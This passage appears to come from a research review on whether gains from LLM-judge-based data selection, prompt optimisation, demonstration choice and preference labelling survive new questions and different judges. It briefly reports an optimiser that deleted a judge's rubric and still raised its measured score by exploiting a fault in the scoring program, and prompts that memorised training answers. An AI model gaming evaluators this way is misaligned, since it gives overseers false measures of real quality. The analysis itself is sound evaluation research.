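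ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo) graded individual training examples for accuracy, and those grades were used to select the data. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4, judged the reported results. It compared two models' answers to the same test question and scored each from 1 to 10, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. GPT-4 scored each pair in both orders, and a model won if its answer scored higher in both, or higher in one and tied in the other.

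The test had 730 questions from four collections. The model trained on the filtered data beat the one trained on all of Alpaca on each collection, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. The version built on LLaMA-2-7B won 296 comparisons against the full-data model, tied 214 and lost 220, a margin of about 10 points (wins minus losses, as a percentage of all comparisons). Against a model trained on 9,000 random examples, it won 296, tied 206 and lost 228, a margin of about 9 points. By GPT-4's judgments, most of the gain came from the choice of examples rather than the smaller training set.

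Models trained on the filtered data also outscored those trained on random data on four benchmarks with fixed correct answers, at both model sizes. Some of these leads were tiny. On the HumanEval coding test, the 7B model led by one problem out of 164 (12.20% against 11.59%). Models trained on the filtered data beat those trained on the full collection on three benchmarks but scored about 2 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Filtering by ChatGPT's scores also removed a larger share of the coding examples than of the rest, cutting them from 718 to 85, and the 7B model showed no advantage in code generation.

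When Claude 2, from Anthropic, did the filtering, about 8,000 examples passed. The resulting 7B model beat the full-collection model on three of the four test collections, with 280 wins and 244 losses overall, and beat a model trained on 8,000 random examples on all four. The method therefore doesn't depend on an OpenAI model as the filter. However, GPT-4 was still the only judge of the reported results, so a fully crossed design would also need a second judge. Because the LLaMA-2 result above used a different base model, the smaller margin here doesn't show that GPT-4 favours ChatGPT's choices.

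In the human study, three people compared the two 13B models' answers to 160 of the test questions, and the majority decided each result. Chen and colleagues report 63 wins for the filtered data, 64 ties and 33 losses, but their breakdown by test collection adds up to 79, 44 and 37. The first set of counts gives the smaller margin, 19 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 7 to 30. This is good evidence that the gain extends beyond GPT-4's own ratings. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from selection, because the model trained on filtered data was compared only with the one trained on the full collection. The instructions also asked people to consider whether an answer was comprehensive, which could favour longer answers.

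### The 1,000 longest answers

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers instead of using a quality score. They compared these with AlpaGasus-1k, the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT had scored highest. The two sets barely overlap. ChatGPT had given most of the longest examples a score of 3.5, well below the AlpaGasus cut-off.

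They trained Llama-2-7B on each set and had two judges compare the models' answers to 1,030 test questions. The percentages below are for the model trained on the longest answers, against the one trained on AlpaGasus-1k.

| Judge | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 67.7 | 16.5 | 15.8 |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 71.9 | 20.8 | 7.3 |

PaLM-2 comes from a different company and had no part in selecting either dataset, so the result isn't specific to GPT-4. But both judges could still favour longer answers. The model trained on the longest answers wrote 225 tokens on average, compared with 100 for AlpaGasus-1k.

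Zhao and colleagues tested this by bringing the lengths closer together. With Llama-2-7B, they prevented the AlpaGasus model from ending an answer before the 150th token. Its answers then averaged 153 tokens, against 202 for the longest-answers model, whose lead fell from 52 points to 34 with GPT-4 as the judge. With Mistral-7B, they asked one model to write more paragraphs and the other to use as few words as possible, which gave averages of 143 and 158 tokens. The lead fell from 53 points to 13 with GPT-4 as the judge, and was 19 with PaLM-2.

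They conclude that length bias doesn't explain their results, but their data support only the weaker conclusion that some of the lead survives and much of it depends on length. Both of their tests can also change the quality of the answers. Forcing a model to write past its natural stopping point can add filler, which would make the longest-answers model look better by comparison, while telling that model to be brief may remove useful content.

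People also preferred the longest-answers model to the one trained on all of Alpaca. It won 71.0% of 425 human judgments, close to its 72.4% with GPT-4 as judge, even though people were told to disregard length. Zhao and colleagues did not run the same study against AlpaGasus-1k, so the human result is little evidence of whether length beats the quality score. The models trained on the two sets scored nearly the same on four fixed-answer tests of knowledge and reasoning, averaging 54.4% for AlpaGasus-1k and 54.1% for the longest answers.

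AlpaGasus-1k's advantage over the full collection was also unstable. Each cell below gives the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, without length correction, followed by the MT-Bench grade.

| Base model | All of Alpaca | AlpaGasus-1k | 1,000 longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.74 / 3.74 | 2.69 / 3.63 | 3.16 / 3.96 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3.90 / 5.40 | 4.87 / 4.70 | 4.80 / 5.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.42 / 5.35 | 4.91 / 6.06 | 7.13 / 5.80 |

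Filtering by ChatGPT's score brought no gain on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench with Llama-2-7B, and with Llama-2-13B it helped on one and hurt on the other. Differences of around a point on AlpacaEval are within sampling error, but the 0.7 drop on MT-Bench is large for a ten-point scale.

### Deita and the comparison with random sampling

Deita, another method from 2023, avoids calling an expensive judge for every example. It works in three steps:

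1. Two smaller models, trained to imitate ChatGPT's grades, score every example. One rates how complex the instruction is and the other rates the quality of the answer.
2. Deita multiplies the two scores and ranks the whole collection by the result.
3. It goes down the ranking and adds an example only if it is not too similar to those already chosen, until it reaches the budget.

Deita also selects for complexity and variety, so a good result can't be credited to the quality score alone. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) reports that in one pool, Deita's quality model gave every single-turn example a 3, so the score could not be used to rank them.

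In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) compared random sampling with four selection strategies: Deita, AlpaGasus, choosing the longest answers, and Cherry, which picks examples where the instruction does little to help a model predict the answer. They used each strategy to select 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples from four collections: Alpaca and Evol-Instruct (both written by language models), Dolly (written by Databricks employees) and FLAN (assembled from existing language tasks). They ran more than 60 configurations, all with LLaMA-7B as the base model.

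The study used four evaluations. It ran AlpacaEval on a fixed sample of 300 prompts, with the correction for length. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count. LLMBar tests whether a model can recognise the answer that follows an instruction. The fourth evaluation was a group of multiple-choice tests.

Only Deita beat random sampling consistently on AlpacaEval. AlpaGasus, Cherry and the longest answers each beat random sampling in some configurations and lost to it in others. Deita lost nearly 15% of its advantage when the number of selected examples grew from 5,000 to 10,000. Cherry was the best strategy on Dolly with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. The standard error of a win rate on 300 prompts is almost 3 points, so some of these reversals may be noise. But a developer choosing a strategy from one such test would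 face the same noise.

No strategy had a dependable lead on the other evaluations:

- On IFEval, random samples were competitive with selected ones.
- On MMLU alone, random sampling came last, but it was competitive on the average of seven multiple-choice tests.
- On LLMBar, training on the full collection beat both selected and random data.

Diddee and Ippolito also drew random samples only from the examples that no strategy had picked. These samples did worse than all the strategies in most evaluations, which suggests that the strategies find useful examples. An ordinary random sample also contains some of those useful examples, which may be why it is hard to beat.

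Scoring all of Alpaca to select data cost about $13 with the AlpaGasus method and $34 with Deita, compared with about $16 to train on the full collection. A selection method that only matches random sampling therefore adds expense without improving the result.

### Larger pools

Developers usually train on far more than 10,000 examples. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selected up to 2.5 million examples from pools of up to 5.8 million. When they chose 326,000 examples for seven tasks at once, most methods did worse than a random sample balanced across data sources. The best method, RDS+, which picks examples that resemble sample questions from the target tasks, averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for random sampling.

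Those experiments did not include an LLM judge's quality score, so they do not directly re-test AlpaGasus or Deita. The same is true of *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024), which used two collections of about a million examples or more to test selection methods that need no outside model. Almost none of these methods significantly beat random selection. Choosing by length worked better than more elaborate quality measures.

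In *H-MSAE*, a closer re-test, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) selected 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in Tulu 3, a public training collection. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and averaged the results of six tests with checkable answers and three scored by judges.

| Selection method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.3 | 55.5 | 57.3 |
| Deita | 44.1 | 55.2 | 57.7 |
| MIG (quality and topic coverage) | 45.3 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
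| H-MSAE (quality and topic coverage) | 46.3 | 58.2 | 61.6 |

Deita performed about as well as random sampling. On the judged tests alone, it did better at the smallest size and worse at the other two. This is weak evidence against quality scores, because the examples Deita selected did not score high on quality. By Deita's own quality model, the 50,000 examples it selected averaged 3.78, slightly below the random sample's 3.85. The complexity score and the similarity check probably outweighed quality in the ranking.

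The two methods that did select high-scoring examples beat random sampling at every size. The researchers had an interest in the success of H-MSAE, their own method, but they also tested it with each part removed in turn. Removing the quality score lowered the 1.7B model's average from 46.8 to 45.4. Scores fell by 0.9 points on the checkable tests and 2.0 on the judged tests, so the quality score's benefit was not confined to the judged tests.

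Length affected this comparison in the opposite direction from the one in *Long Is More*. Deita's quality model tends to prefer shorter examples, so Cui and colleagues set quotas for different lengths. Removing only the quotas lowered the average by 1.1 points, nearly as much as removing the quality score. A filter can therefore favor longer or shorter examples, and a comparison that doesn't account for this can mistake an effect of length for an effect of quality.

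Selection by score did keep its advantage in a narrower field, scientific summarization. *Less is More* (2026) selected training data from 100,000 examples using AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether a summary is faithful to its source. Models trained on the selected data had higher overall scores than models trained on random data at every size tested. However, AlignScore was also one of the measures used to evaluate the models, so part of the gain may be a fit to that measure. Training on all 100,000 examples gave the highest score on G-Eval, which uses an LLM judge.

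### Changing the judge and changing the setting

A gain that disappears may have been judge-specific overfitting, or the method may work only with certain budgets, source data or tasks.

*Long Is More* provides the closest available test for overfitting to the judge. It compared both AlpaGasus-1k and the full-collection model with the longest-answers model, so the two can be compared indirectly. With GPT-4 as judge, the longest-answers model led the full-collection model by 57.2 points and AlpaGasus-1k by 51.9, which puts AlpaGasus-1k 5.3 points ahead of the full-collection model. With PaLM-2 as judge, the leads were 71.4 and 64.6, which puts AlpaGasus-1k 6.8 points ahead.

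The advantage of ChatGPT's selection was no smaller under PaLM-2 than under OpenAI's judges, which suggests that the selection didn't mainly suit OpenAI's judges. The standard error of each difference is about 3 points, so the comparison rules out only a large effect. It also can't detect preferences that all three models share.

Other failures occurred without any change of judge. *CrowdSelect* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, as the judge for both MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. It trained four small models on data selected by IFD, the difficulty score behind Cherry. All four scored below their random-selection counterparts on MT-Bench and above them on Arena-Hard. Since the judge was the same, the reversal must come from the questions or the scoring format.

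Ivison and colleagues found an even larger reversal across tasks when they selected 326,000 examples by IFD. The model scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 43.2 for balanced random data, but on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, it scored 17.0 instead of 87.9. They attribute the high AlpacaEval score to IFD's bias toward text from GPT models, since training on such text helps on that benchmark. AlpacaEval alone would have shown a gain of 14 points, and having a second judge score the same chat answers might not have revealed the loss on SQuAD.

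The source data can also change the result. When Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT's scores to pick 1,000 examples from Evol-Instruct instead of Alpaca, the Llama-2-7B model trained on them had a 4.32% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 3.44% when trained on all of Evol-Instruct and 4.09% when trained on its longest answers. On Alpaca, selecting by score had done worst of the three. They suggest that Evol-Instruct has better data to begin with, so even ChatGPT's scores can pick out effective examples.

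## How much survives when prompts and demonstrations are chosen by score?

Changing a prompt doesn't require training, so developers can easily try many versions and keep the one that scores best. Researchers can then easily check the winner by running the old and new prompts on hundreds of new questions. Lumer and colleagues did the most thorough check. Their research agent gained much less on new tasks than on the tasks used to choose its prompts. They also repeated the search, tested two explanations for the smaller gain, and tried a judge from another company.

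### How GEPA rewrites prompts

They used an automatic optimiser called GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name. It needs some training tasks to learn from and some validation tasks for comparing prompts. The search works as follows:

1. GEPA starts with a pool that contains only the original prompts.
2. It draws a candidate from the pool at random. Only candidates with the top score on at least one validation task are eligible, and those that lead on many tasks have a higher chance.
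3. It runs the candidate on a few training tasks and records every step, the score and written feedback on what went wrong.
4. A language model reads these records and rewrites one of the candidate's prompts.
5. If the new version scores higher on the same few tasks, GEPA scores it on all the validation tasks and adds it to the pool.
6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

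The last step inflates the winner's validation score on average, for the reasons given earlier, so Agrawal and colleagues report results on separate test questions. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score on six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2.

Testing on separate questions can also expose a bad choice. On one instruction-following benchmark, a variant of GEPA returned a prompt that scored 28.2 with the small model Qwen3 8B, while the original prompt scored 36.9. The original was also a candidate, so the new prompt must have scored at least as well on the validation questions used for selection.

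### From 24 tasks to 500

The agent in the study by Lumer and colleagues has two parts, both running on GPT-5.4. An orchestrator plans the work and writes a report with citations, and a researcher searches a fixed collection of documents. GEPA rewrote the instructions for both, with GPT-5.5 doing the rewriting. Each report received a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \text{gate} \times (0.25\,\text{links} + 0.30\,\text{relevance} + 0.30\,\text{support} + 0.15\,\text{numbering}).$$

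The gate is 1 if the report answers the question correctly and 0 otherwise, so a report with a wrong answer scores 0 regardless of its citations. The first three terms in the brackets are the shares of citations that lead to a document in the collection, that cite a document on the right topic, and that cite a document supporting the specific claim. The last term checks that the references are in order. GPT-5-mini judged relevance and GPT-5.4-mini judged support. Ordinary programs checked links and numbering. They also decided the gate's value in most cases, and GPT-5-mini decided the near misses.

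The researchers used 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 test tasks, with no source article shared between groups. They ran the whole search three times.

| Run | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 test tasks | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 76% |

All three searches found better prompts, since the 95% interval around each test gain excludes zero. On average, half of the validation gain survived. The share that survived in each run is much less certain. Judging by how much the gain varied between test tasks, a gain measured on 24 tasks has a standard error of roughly 0.065, so the difference between 39% and 76% may be due to chance.

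### Luck or memorised answers?

The same judges scored the validation and test tasks, so any consistent bias in their scoring would have raised both gains. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two gains is therefore luck in selection.

With only 24 tasks, luck could explain most of the loss. In the first run, GEPA had six rewrites to choose from. If all six had been equally good, the top one's validation gain would have been too high by about 1.27 standard errors on average, or 0.08. The actual excess averaged 0.106 over the three runs. The 0.08 estimate is rough because each rewrite builds on an earlier one.

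Memorisation was the other possible explanation. In the first run's winning prompt, memorised training questions and answers took up 52% of the orchestrator's instructions and 39% of the researcher's. These answers were unlikely to raise the validation score, because the validation tasks came from different articles. Lumer and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly by running the original and winning prompts on the 24 training questions. The gain was 0.090, close to the 0.079 on unrelated tasks and far below 0.202. The share of reports passing the answer check stayed at 92%.

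They then wrote 96 new questions about the training articles. The gain was 0.071 for articles whose answers appeared in the prompt and 0.154 for the others. If memorised answers explained the gain, it should have been larger for the first group, although each figure comes from only 48 questions.

The researchers also argue that the loss varied too much between runs, from 0.034 to 0.160, to come from memorisation. This evidence is weaker because each run produced a different prompt and could have memorised a different amount.

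The rest of the winning prompt was general rules, such as putting the answer first, attaching one citation to each claim and checking that the cited page supports it. On 200 test tasks, the average share of citations that supported their claims rose from 53% to 62%. On 100 test tasks, the full prompt scored 0.083 higher than the original, and the version without the memorised answers scored 0.047 higher. The difference of 0.036 has an interval from −0.021 to 0.096, so the test was too small to tell whether removing the answers did any harm. Lumer and colleagues made the shorter prompt by editing GEPA's result, though they call it a hand-written recipe, so its score doesn't show that a person would have found the same rules without the search.

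### What the optimiser learns from the judge

GEPA normally receives comments on each part of the score, for example that a link failed or that a source didn't support a claim. In a further experiment, the researchers varied this feedback and ran GEPA twice with each version. They then rescored all the resulting prompts with the standard judges on 120 test tasks.

| Feedback during the search | Validation gain | Test gain |
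|---|---|---|
| Comments on each part of the score | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| The same comments, with a coarser three-level score | 0.150 | 0.079 |
| The same comments, with every report judged three times | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| One overall number | 0.040 | −0.021 |

Judging every report three times did not reduce the loss, which was 0.05 compared with 0.04 for a single judgment. Repetition averages out randomness in the verdicts, but the search still depends on which 24 tasks happen to be in the validation set.

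When the only feedback was one overall number, the validation score rose on average while the test score fell. Lumer and colleagues conclude that detailed comments make the gain carry over to new tasks. This is plausible, because a low score alone doesn't show what to fix. But one of the two single-number runs found no improvement, so the average fall in test score comes entirely from the other. That run must have gained about 0.08 on validation and lost about 0.04 on the test, and a loss of that size on 120 tasks is within sampling error. It is safer to conclude that a single number led to little or no improvement.

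### Another judge and a human check

Testing on new tasks can show whether a gain came from luck, but not whether it came from a preference of the judges. Here the agent, the rewriting model and the judges all came from OpenAI, so Lumer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, rescore the reports for 12 test tasks. The gain was 0.129 with Claude as the judge and 0.069 with the original judges on the same tasks, which gives no sign that the OpenAI judges inflated the gain. But a gain measured on 12 tasks has a standard error of roughly 0.09, so neither figure is clearly above zero, and the check could easily miss a moderate amount of overfitting to the original judges.

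One of the researchers also labelled 48 pairs of claims and cited sources without seeing the judges' decisions, and the published comparison covers 45 of them. The researcher and the original judges agreed on support in 80% of cases and on relevance in 78%. In seven of the nine disagreements about support, the judge had accepted a source that the researcher rejected.

The only annotator for this check worked on the study. More importantly, the check tests the judge's individual verdicts and does not compare the reports from the two prompts. A lenient judge inflates the gain only if it is more lenient towards the new prompt's citations. The check doesn't measure that difference, so it gives no human estimate of how much of the gain is real.

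### When two judges each choose a prompt

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of changing the judge in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*. They tuned prompts for answering open questions from Swiss law exams. The optimiser, ProTeGi, has a language model criticise weak answers and edit the prompt to fix them. Over six rounds, it kept whichever version scored highest on 240 questions. For each of four models, they ran the search once with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and once with Qwen3-32B. Both judges then scored both resulting prompts on 2,541 new questions.

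This is the crossed design described earlier, so we can calculate the judge-specific part of the gain. All figures in the table are points on a 100-point scale. The number before each arrow is the gain under the judge that selected the prompt, and the number after it is the gain under the other judge.

| Model answering | DeepSeek-V3 selects | Qwen3-32B selects | Judge-specific part |
|---|---|---|---|
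| gpt-oss-20b | 3.40 → 2.31 | 5.45 → 7.17 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.79 → 1.00 | 4.20 → 3.50 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.72 → 3.21 | 6.51 → 3.92 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.97 → 5.77 | 6.74 → 12.06 | −2.6 |

All eight gains remained positive when the other judge scored them, and the share of the gain that survived ranged from 36% to 179%. The share above 100% means that DeepSeek-V3 scored the old and new answers further apart than the first judge did, not that the prompt itself improved. Given the published standard errors, the lowest share could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 80%.

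These shares exclude selection luck because both gains are measured on new questions. The judge-specific part averages 0.1 points over the four models, which suggests little consistent overfitting to either judge. But it ranges from −2.6 to 2.1 points, and some of that spread is probably variation between searches, since there was only one search per judge and model.

Elganayni and colleagues instead argue that criticism from DeepSeek-V3, the stricter judge, led to narrow prompts that overfitted to it, while Qwen3-32B's more lenient feedback led to flexible ones. The DeepSeek prompts do contain oddly specific instructions, such as how to treat one kind of partnership under tax law. But if those prompts had mainly been fitted to DeepSeek-V3's scoring, DeepSeek-V3 should have scored them higher than the prompts selected by Qwen3-32B. For three of the four models, it scored them lower. A simpler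 explanation is that the Qwen searches found better prompts by both judges' standards. With only two judges, the experiment can't show that leniency was the reason.

Selecting with several judges at once did not help. For one model, the researchers selected a prompt by the lowest of three judges' scores, which should make it hard to exploit any one judge's quirks. The chosen prompt gained 0.79 points on that combined score and 0.99 under Qwen3-32B alone, but lost 0.78 under DeepSeek-V3. The researchers suggest that the judges' criticisms called for opposite changes to the prompt.

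The two judges could still share an error. The researchers read the answers to the ten questions with the largest score gains and found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible. All the improved answers were also longer. Because the researchers read only the questions with the largest gains, we can't tell from their reading whether lawyers would find the same average gain.

### Judges that compare two prompts

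*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which a judge compares answers from two prompts and picks the better one. The method uses most of its comparisons on promising prompts and creates new versions of the leading one. Llama 3.3 was the judge while prompts were being chosen, and it also gave the final grades, from 1 to 5, on a test of search questions with reference answers.

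To check whether their method had fitted its prompts to Llama's preferences, the researchers took ten of its prompts and ten from a rival optimiser called SPO, and had four other judges regrade the stored answers. The new method's lead was 0.18 with Llama, 0.12 with Mistral-Large, 0.19 with GPT-4o, 0.20 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.09 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The average across the four other judges is 0.15, or 83% of the original lead. The margins of error are about as large as the differences between judges, so it isn't clear that any of the four leads really differs from Llama's.

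This is a share of the lead over SPO, not of the gain over an ordinary prompt. SPO also uses a judge to choose prompts, so any gain both methods made by fitting judges' preferences cancels out. Judging against reference answers also left less room for personal taste than judging responses to an open-ended question would.

The human check is similarly limited, because the researchers chose only questions where Llama had given the two methods' answers different grades. Ten volunteers compared the answers to 20 of these questions without knowing which method had produced which, and on average 87% of them agreed with Llama's verdict. This supports Llama's judgment of which answer was better, but not the size of the average lead.

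Sixteen reasoning tasks with known correct answers give better evidence of a real gain, because the final score doesn't depend on a judge. Prompts chosen using Llama's preference judgments were more accurate than no special prompt on 14 tasks and less accurate on two. On an object-tracking task, accuracy rose from 50% to 64%.

The judge's ability still limited the search. On a geometry task, when two prompts led to different answers, Llama picked the correct one only 59% of the time, barely better than guessing. Choosing the prompt by Llama's preferences gave accuracy 11.4 points lower than choosing it by the correct answers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet picked correctly 87% of the time and led the search to better prompts. A weak judge can therefore reduce the real gain by picking worse prompts, as well as overstate it.

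In the worst case, a search exploits a fault in the scoring program and none of the gain is real. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that deleted a judge's rubric and still improved the measured result, because the scoring program replaced the unreadable ratings with a default value closer to the human average.

### Choosing demonstrations

Demonstrations can give answers a preferred style without any written rule. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who also ran the longest-answers comparison, searched for good demonstrations, starting with URIAL, an existing prompt with a set of rules and three demonstrations. URIAL makes a base model, which has had no training in following instructions, behave more like an assistant. Its example answers open with a friendly greeting, work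 through the question in a list and end with an engaging summary.

The researchers drew 100 examples from SkillMix, a collection of questions and answers written by GPT-4-Turbo, and tried each one as a fourth demonstration. GPT-4-Turbo graded the resulting answers to the first question in each of MT-Bench's 80 conversations, and the researchers kept the example with the highest average grade. They added a fifth and a sixth in the same way, from a smaller pool. GPT-4 then graded answers from the chosen prompts on the same 80 questions. The researchers used the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 as an outside test.

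| Prompt | Mistral-7B: MT-Bench | Mistral-7B: AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1-8B: MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 7.00 | 8.22 | 6.95 | 7.28 |
| One example added | 7.52 | 7.53 | 7.61 | 8.61 |
| Two added | 7.47 | 7.78 | 7.77 | 8.16 |
| Three added | 7.43 | 8.55 | 7.81 | 8.19 |

Switching the judge from GPT-4-Turbo to GPT-4 does little to rule out luck. The models always output the most probable next word, so GPT-4 was probably grading the same answers that had scored highest in the search. An example that happened to suit those 80 questions would score well with both judges.

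Most of the 100 candidates raised the MT-Bench score when added as the fourth demonstration, so some of the gain also comes from having another example. Adding one chosen example matched the best score from adding many random ones, but that comparison favours the chosen example, which was picked because it gave the highest score on those questions.

Adding three examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.81 and its AlpacaEval win rate from 7.28% to 8.19%. Adding one example raised Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score from 7.00 to 7.52 but lowered its AlpacaEval win rate from 8.22% to 7.53%. The standard error of a difference between two such win rates is roughly 1.3 percentage points, so neither AlpacaEval change is clearly different from zero.

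Zhao and colleagues repeated the search for Mistral-7B with candidates from Evol-Instruct. Adding one example again raised the MT-Bench score and slightly lowered the AlpacaEval score, while adding three raised AlpacaEval from 8.09% to 9.22%. In all three searches, the prompt with three added examples scored higher than URIAL on both benchmarks. The researchers conclude that the search did not completely overfit to MT-Bench, which is fair because scores on both benchmarks mostly rose, though only slightly.

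We can't calculate what share of the gain survived from these results, because MT-Bench grades and AlpacaEval win rates are on different scales. For Llama-3.1-8B, dividing the AlpacaEval gain of 0.91 percentage points by the MT-Bench gain of 0.86 grade points gives 1.06, but this doesn't mean that the whole gain survived. A model that loses more than 90% of its comparisons could give much better answers and still lose most of them. Grading answers to new questions on MT-Bench's scale would make the two gains comparable.

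AlpacaEval is also not an independent check here, because its judge and the one that chose the demonstrations are both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. It uses different questions and a different format, but any preferences the two versions share would still affect the scores.

Choosing demonstrations by the score of the first answer can also hide a loss later in the conversation. URIAL raised Mistral-7B's grade for first answers from 6.52 to 6.99 but lowered its grade for follow-up answers from 5.68 to 5.55. Adding random single-question demonstrations lowered the follow-up grade further. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model copies the single-question format. When they extended URIAL's demonstrations to include a follow-up question, the follow-up grade rose for both models.

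A later method was also tuned on the benchmark used for its main result. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, show the model its demonstrations only while it writes the first ten tokens, then replace them with a stored copy of some of its internal activations. They chose how many layers to copy by the win rate on AlpacaEval. On that benchmark, Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.4% with ordinary demonstrations to 44.3% with the new method. On a second benchmark, graded from 1 to 5, helpfulness rose from 4.70 to 4.79 and clarity stayed almost the same.

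People also compared the method's answers with those of a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions. They preferred the method's answers in 35.4% of cases and the trained model's in 24.1%, and the rest were ties. They did not compare the method with ordinary demonstrations, the baseline for the reported gain, so the human result can't show how much of that gain was real.

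## How much survives when a judge labels or picks preference pairs?

In preference optimisation, a judge can label the better answer in each pair, and a score from a judge or another model can determine which pairs to train on. A wrong label trains the model to prefer the answer people like less, while a poor choice of pairs mostly wastes the labelling budget.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training can amplify even a slight preference in the labels. They used DPO to train a small Llama model to prefer answers with three bold headings over answers with two, and its average number of headings per answer rose from 5.9 to 81.1. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading answers alone lowered the average to 4.4. DPO rewards the difference between two answers, so a judge that consistently picks the slightly longer or tidier one can push a model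 far beyond anything in the data.

### GPT-4 labels the pairs and scores the result

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a widely used collection of judge-labelled answers. They gathered 63,967 instructions and had four models answer each one. GPT-4 read the four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and some older human preference data, then used it to tune a 13-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's average win rate on three sets of questions rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. On question-answering tests with fixed answers, its average score rose only from 63.3% to 64.3%.

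They also had Claude 3 Sonnet and three human annotators judge a sample of comparisons. They dropped the cases where all three annotators disagreed, which left 266. The table gives their model's win rates in percent.

| Judge | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 67.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.1 | 59.6 | 73.5 | 76.1 |
| People (majority vote) | 78.5 | 68.1 | 46.3 | 64.3 |

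GPT-4's average win rate for the model is only 3 points above the human average, but the gap is much larger on some datasets. People rated the model 11 points higher than GPT-4 did on Evol-Instruct and nearly 15 points lower on UltraChat. Nobody collected human verdicts on the model before tuning, so we can't calculate how much tuning improved its human win rate.

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned the UltraFeedback ratings into preference pairs. For each prompt, they marked the answer with the highest average rating as better and drew the worse answer at random from the other three. They started from a version of Mistral-7B that they had already fine-tuned on chat data. GPT-4 was the judge for both benchmarks.

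| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| Then fine-tuned on the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.54 |
| Then one pass of DPO on the pairs, instead | 7.00 | 86.07 |
| Published model, with three passes of DPO | 7.34 | 90.60 |

One pass of DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 0.4 points, well within its standard error of about 1.2. The published Zephyr model did better, but the researchers had compared several training lengths on MT-Bench, so some of its lead there may be luck. They name their reliance on GPT-4 as a judge as the main limitation, because it tends to favour wordy answers that may be wrong and models trained on its own output. Without a second judge or a human comparison, there is no way to tell how much of Zephyr's gain came from these biases.

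Later work did find that training on GPT-4's labels raised scores on tests that don't use a judge. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained two models on UltraFeedback pairs and ran 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar skills. The average score rose from 50.1 to 51.4 for a Llama model and from 56.6 to 58.4 for a Qwen model. The gains are modest and don't show whether the models became better at open-ended conversation.

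Djuhera and colleagues also checked the labels with a separate reward model. In UltraFeedback and three other collections, it gave the answer labeled as preferred the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. Either the label or the reward model could be wrong in the remaining pairs, so the rate of disagreement doesn't show how many labels are wrong.

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, also trained on GPT-4's labels and reported AlpacaEval scores, but with two safeguards. They compared training settings by accuracy on held-out preference pairs instead of by benchmark score, and they tested whether the models kept their general abilities.

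### Labels that need no judge

Geng and colleagues tested how much the judge's labels contribute by replacing them with a simple rule. They had two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, answer about 265,000 prompts and always marked the larger model's answer as better. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model, on the pairs. For comparison, they relabelled the same pairs with GPT-4o and trained the model again. GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5% of pairs.

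| Test | Before DPO | Size rule | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 66.1 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 42.6 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 71.3 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.7 | 62.4 |
| Average of 11 tests | 57.2 | 63.4 | 62.9 |

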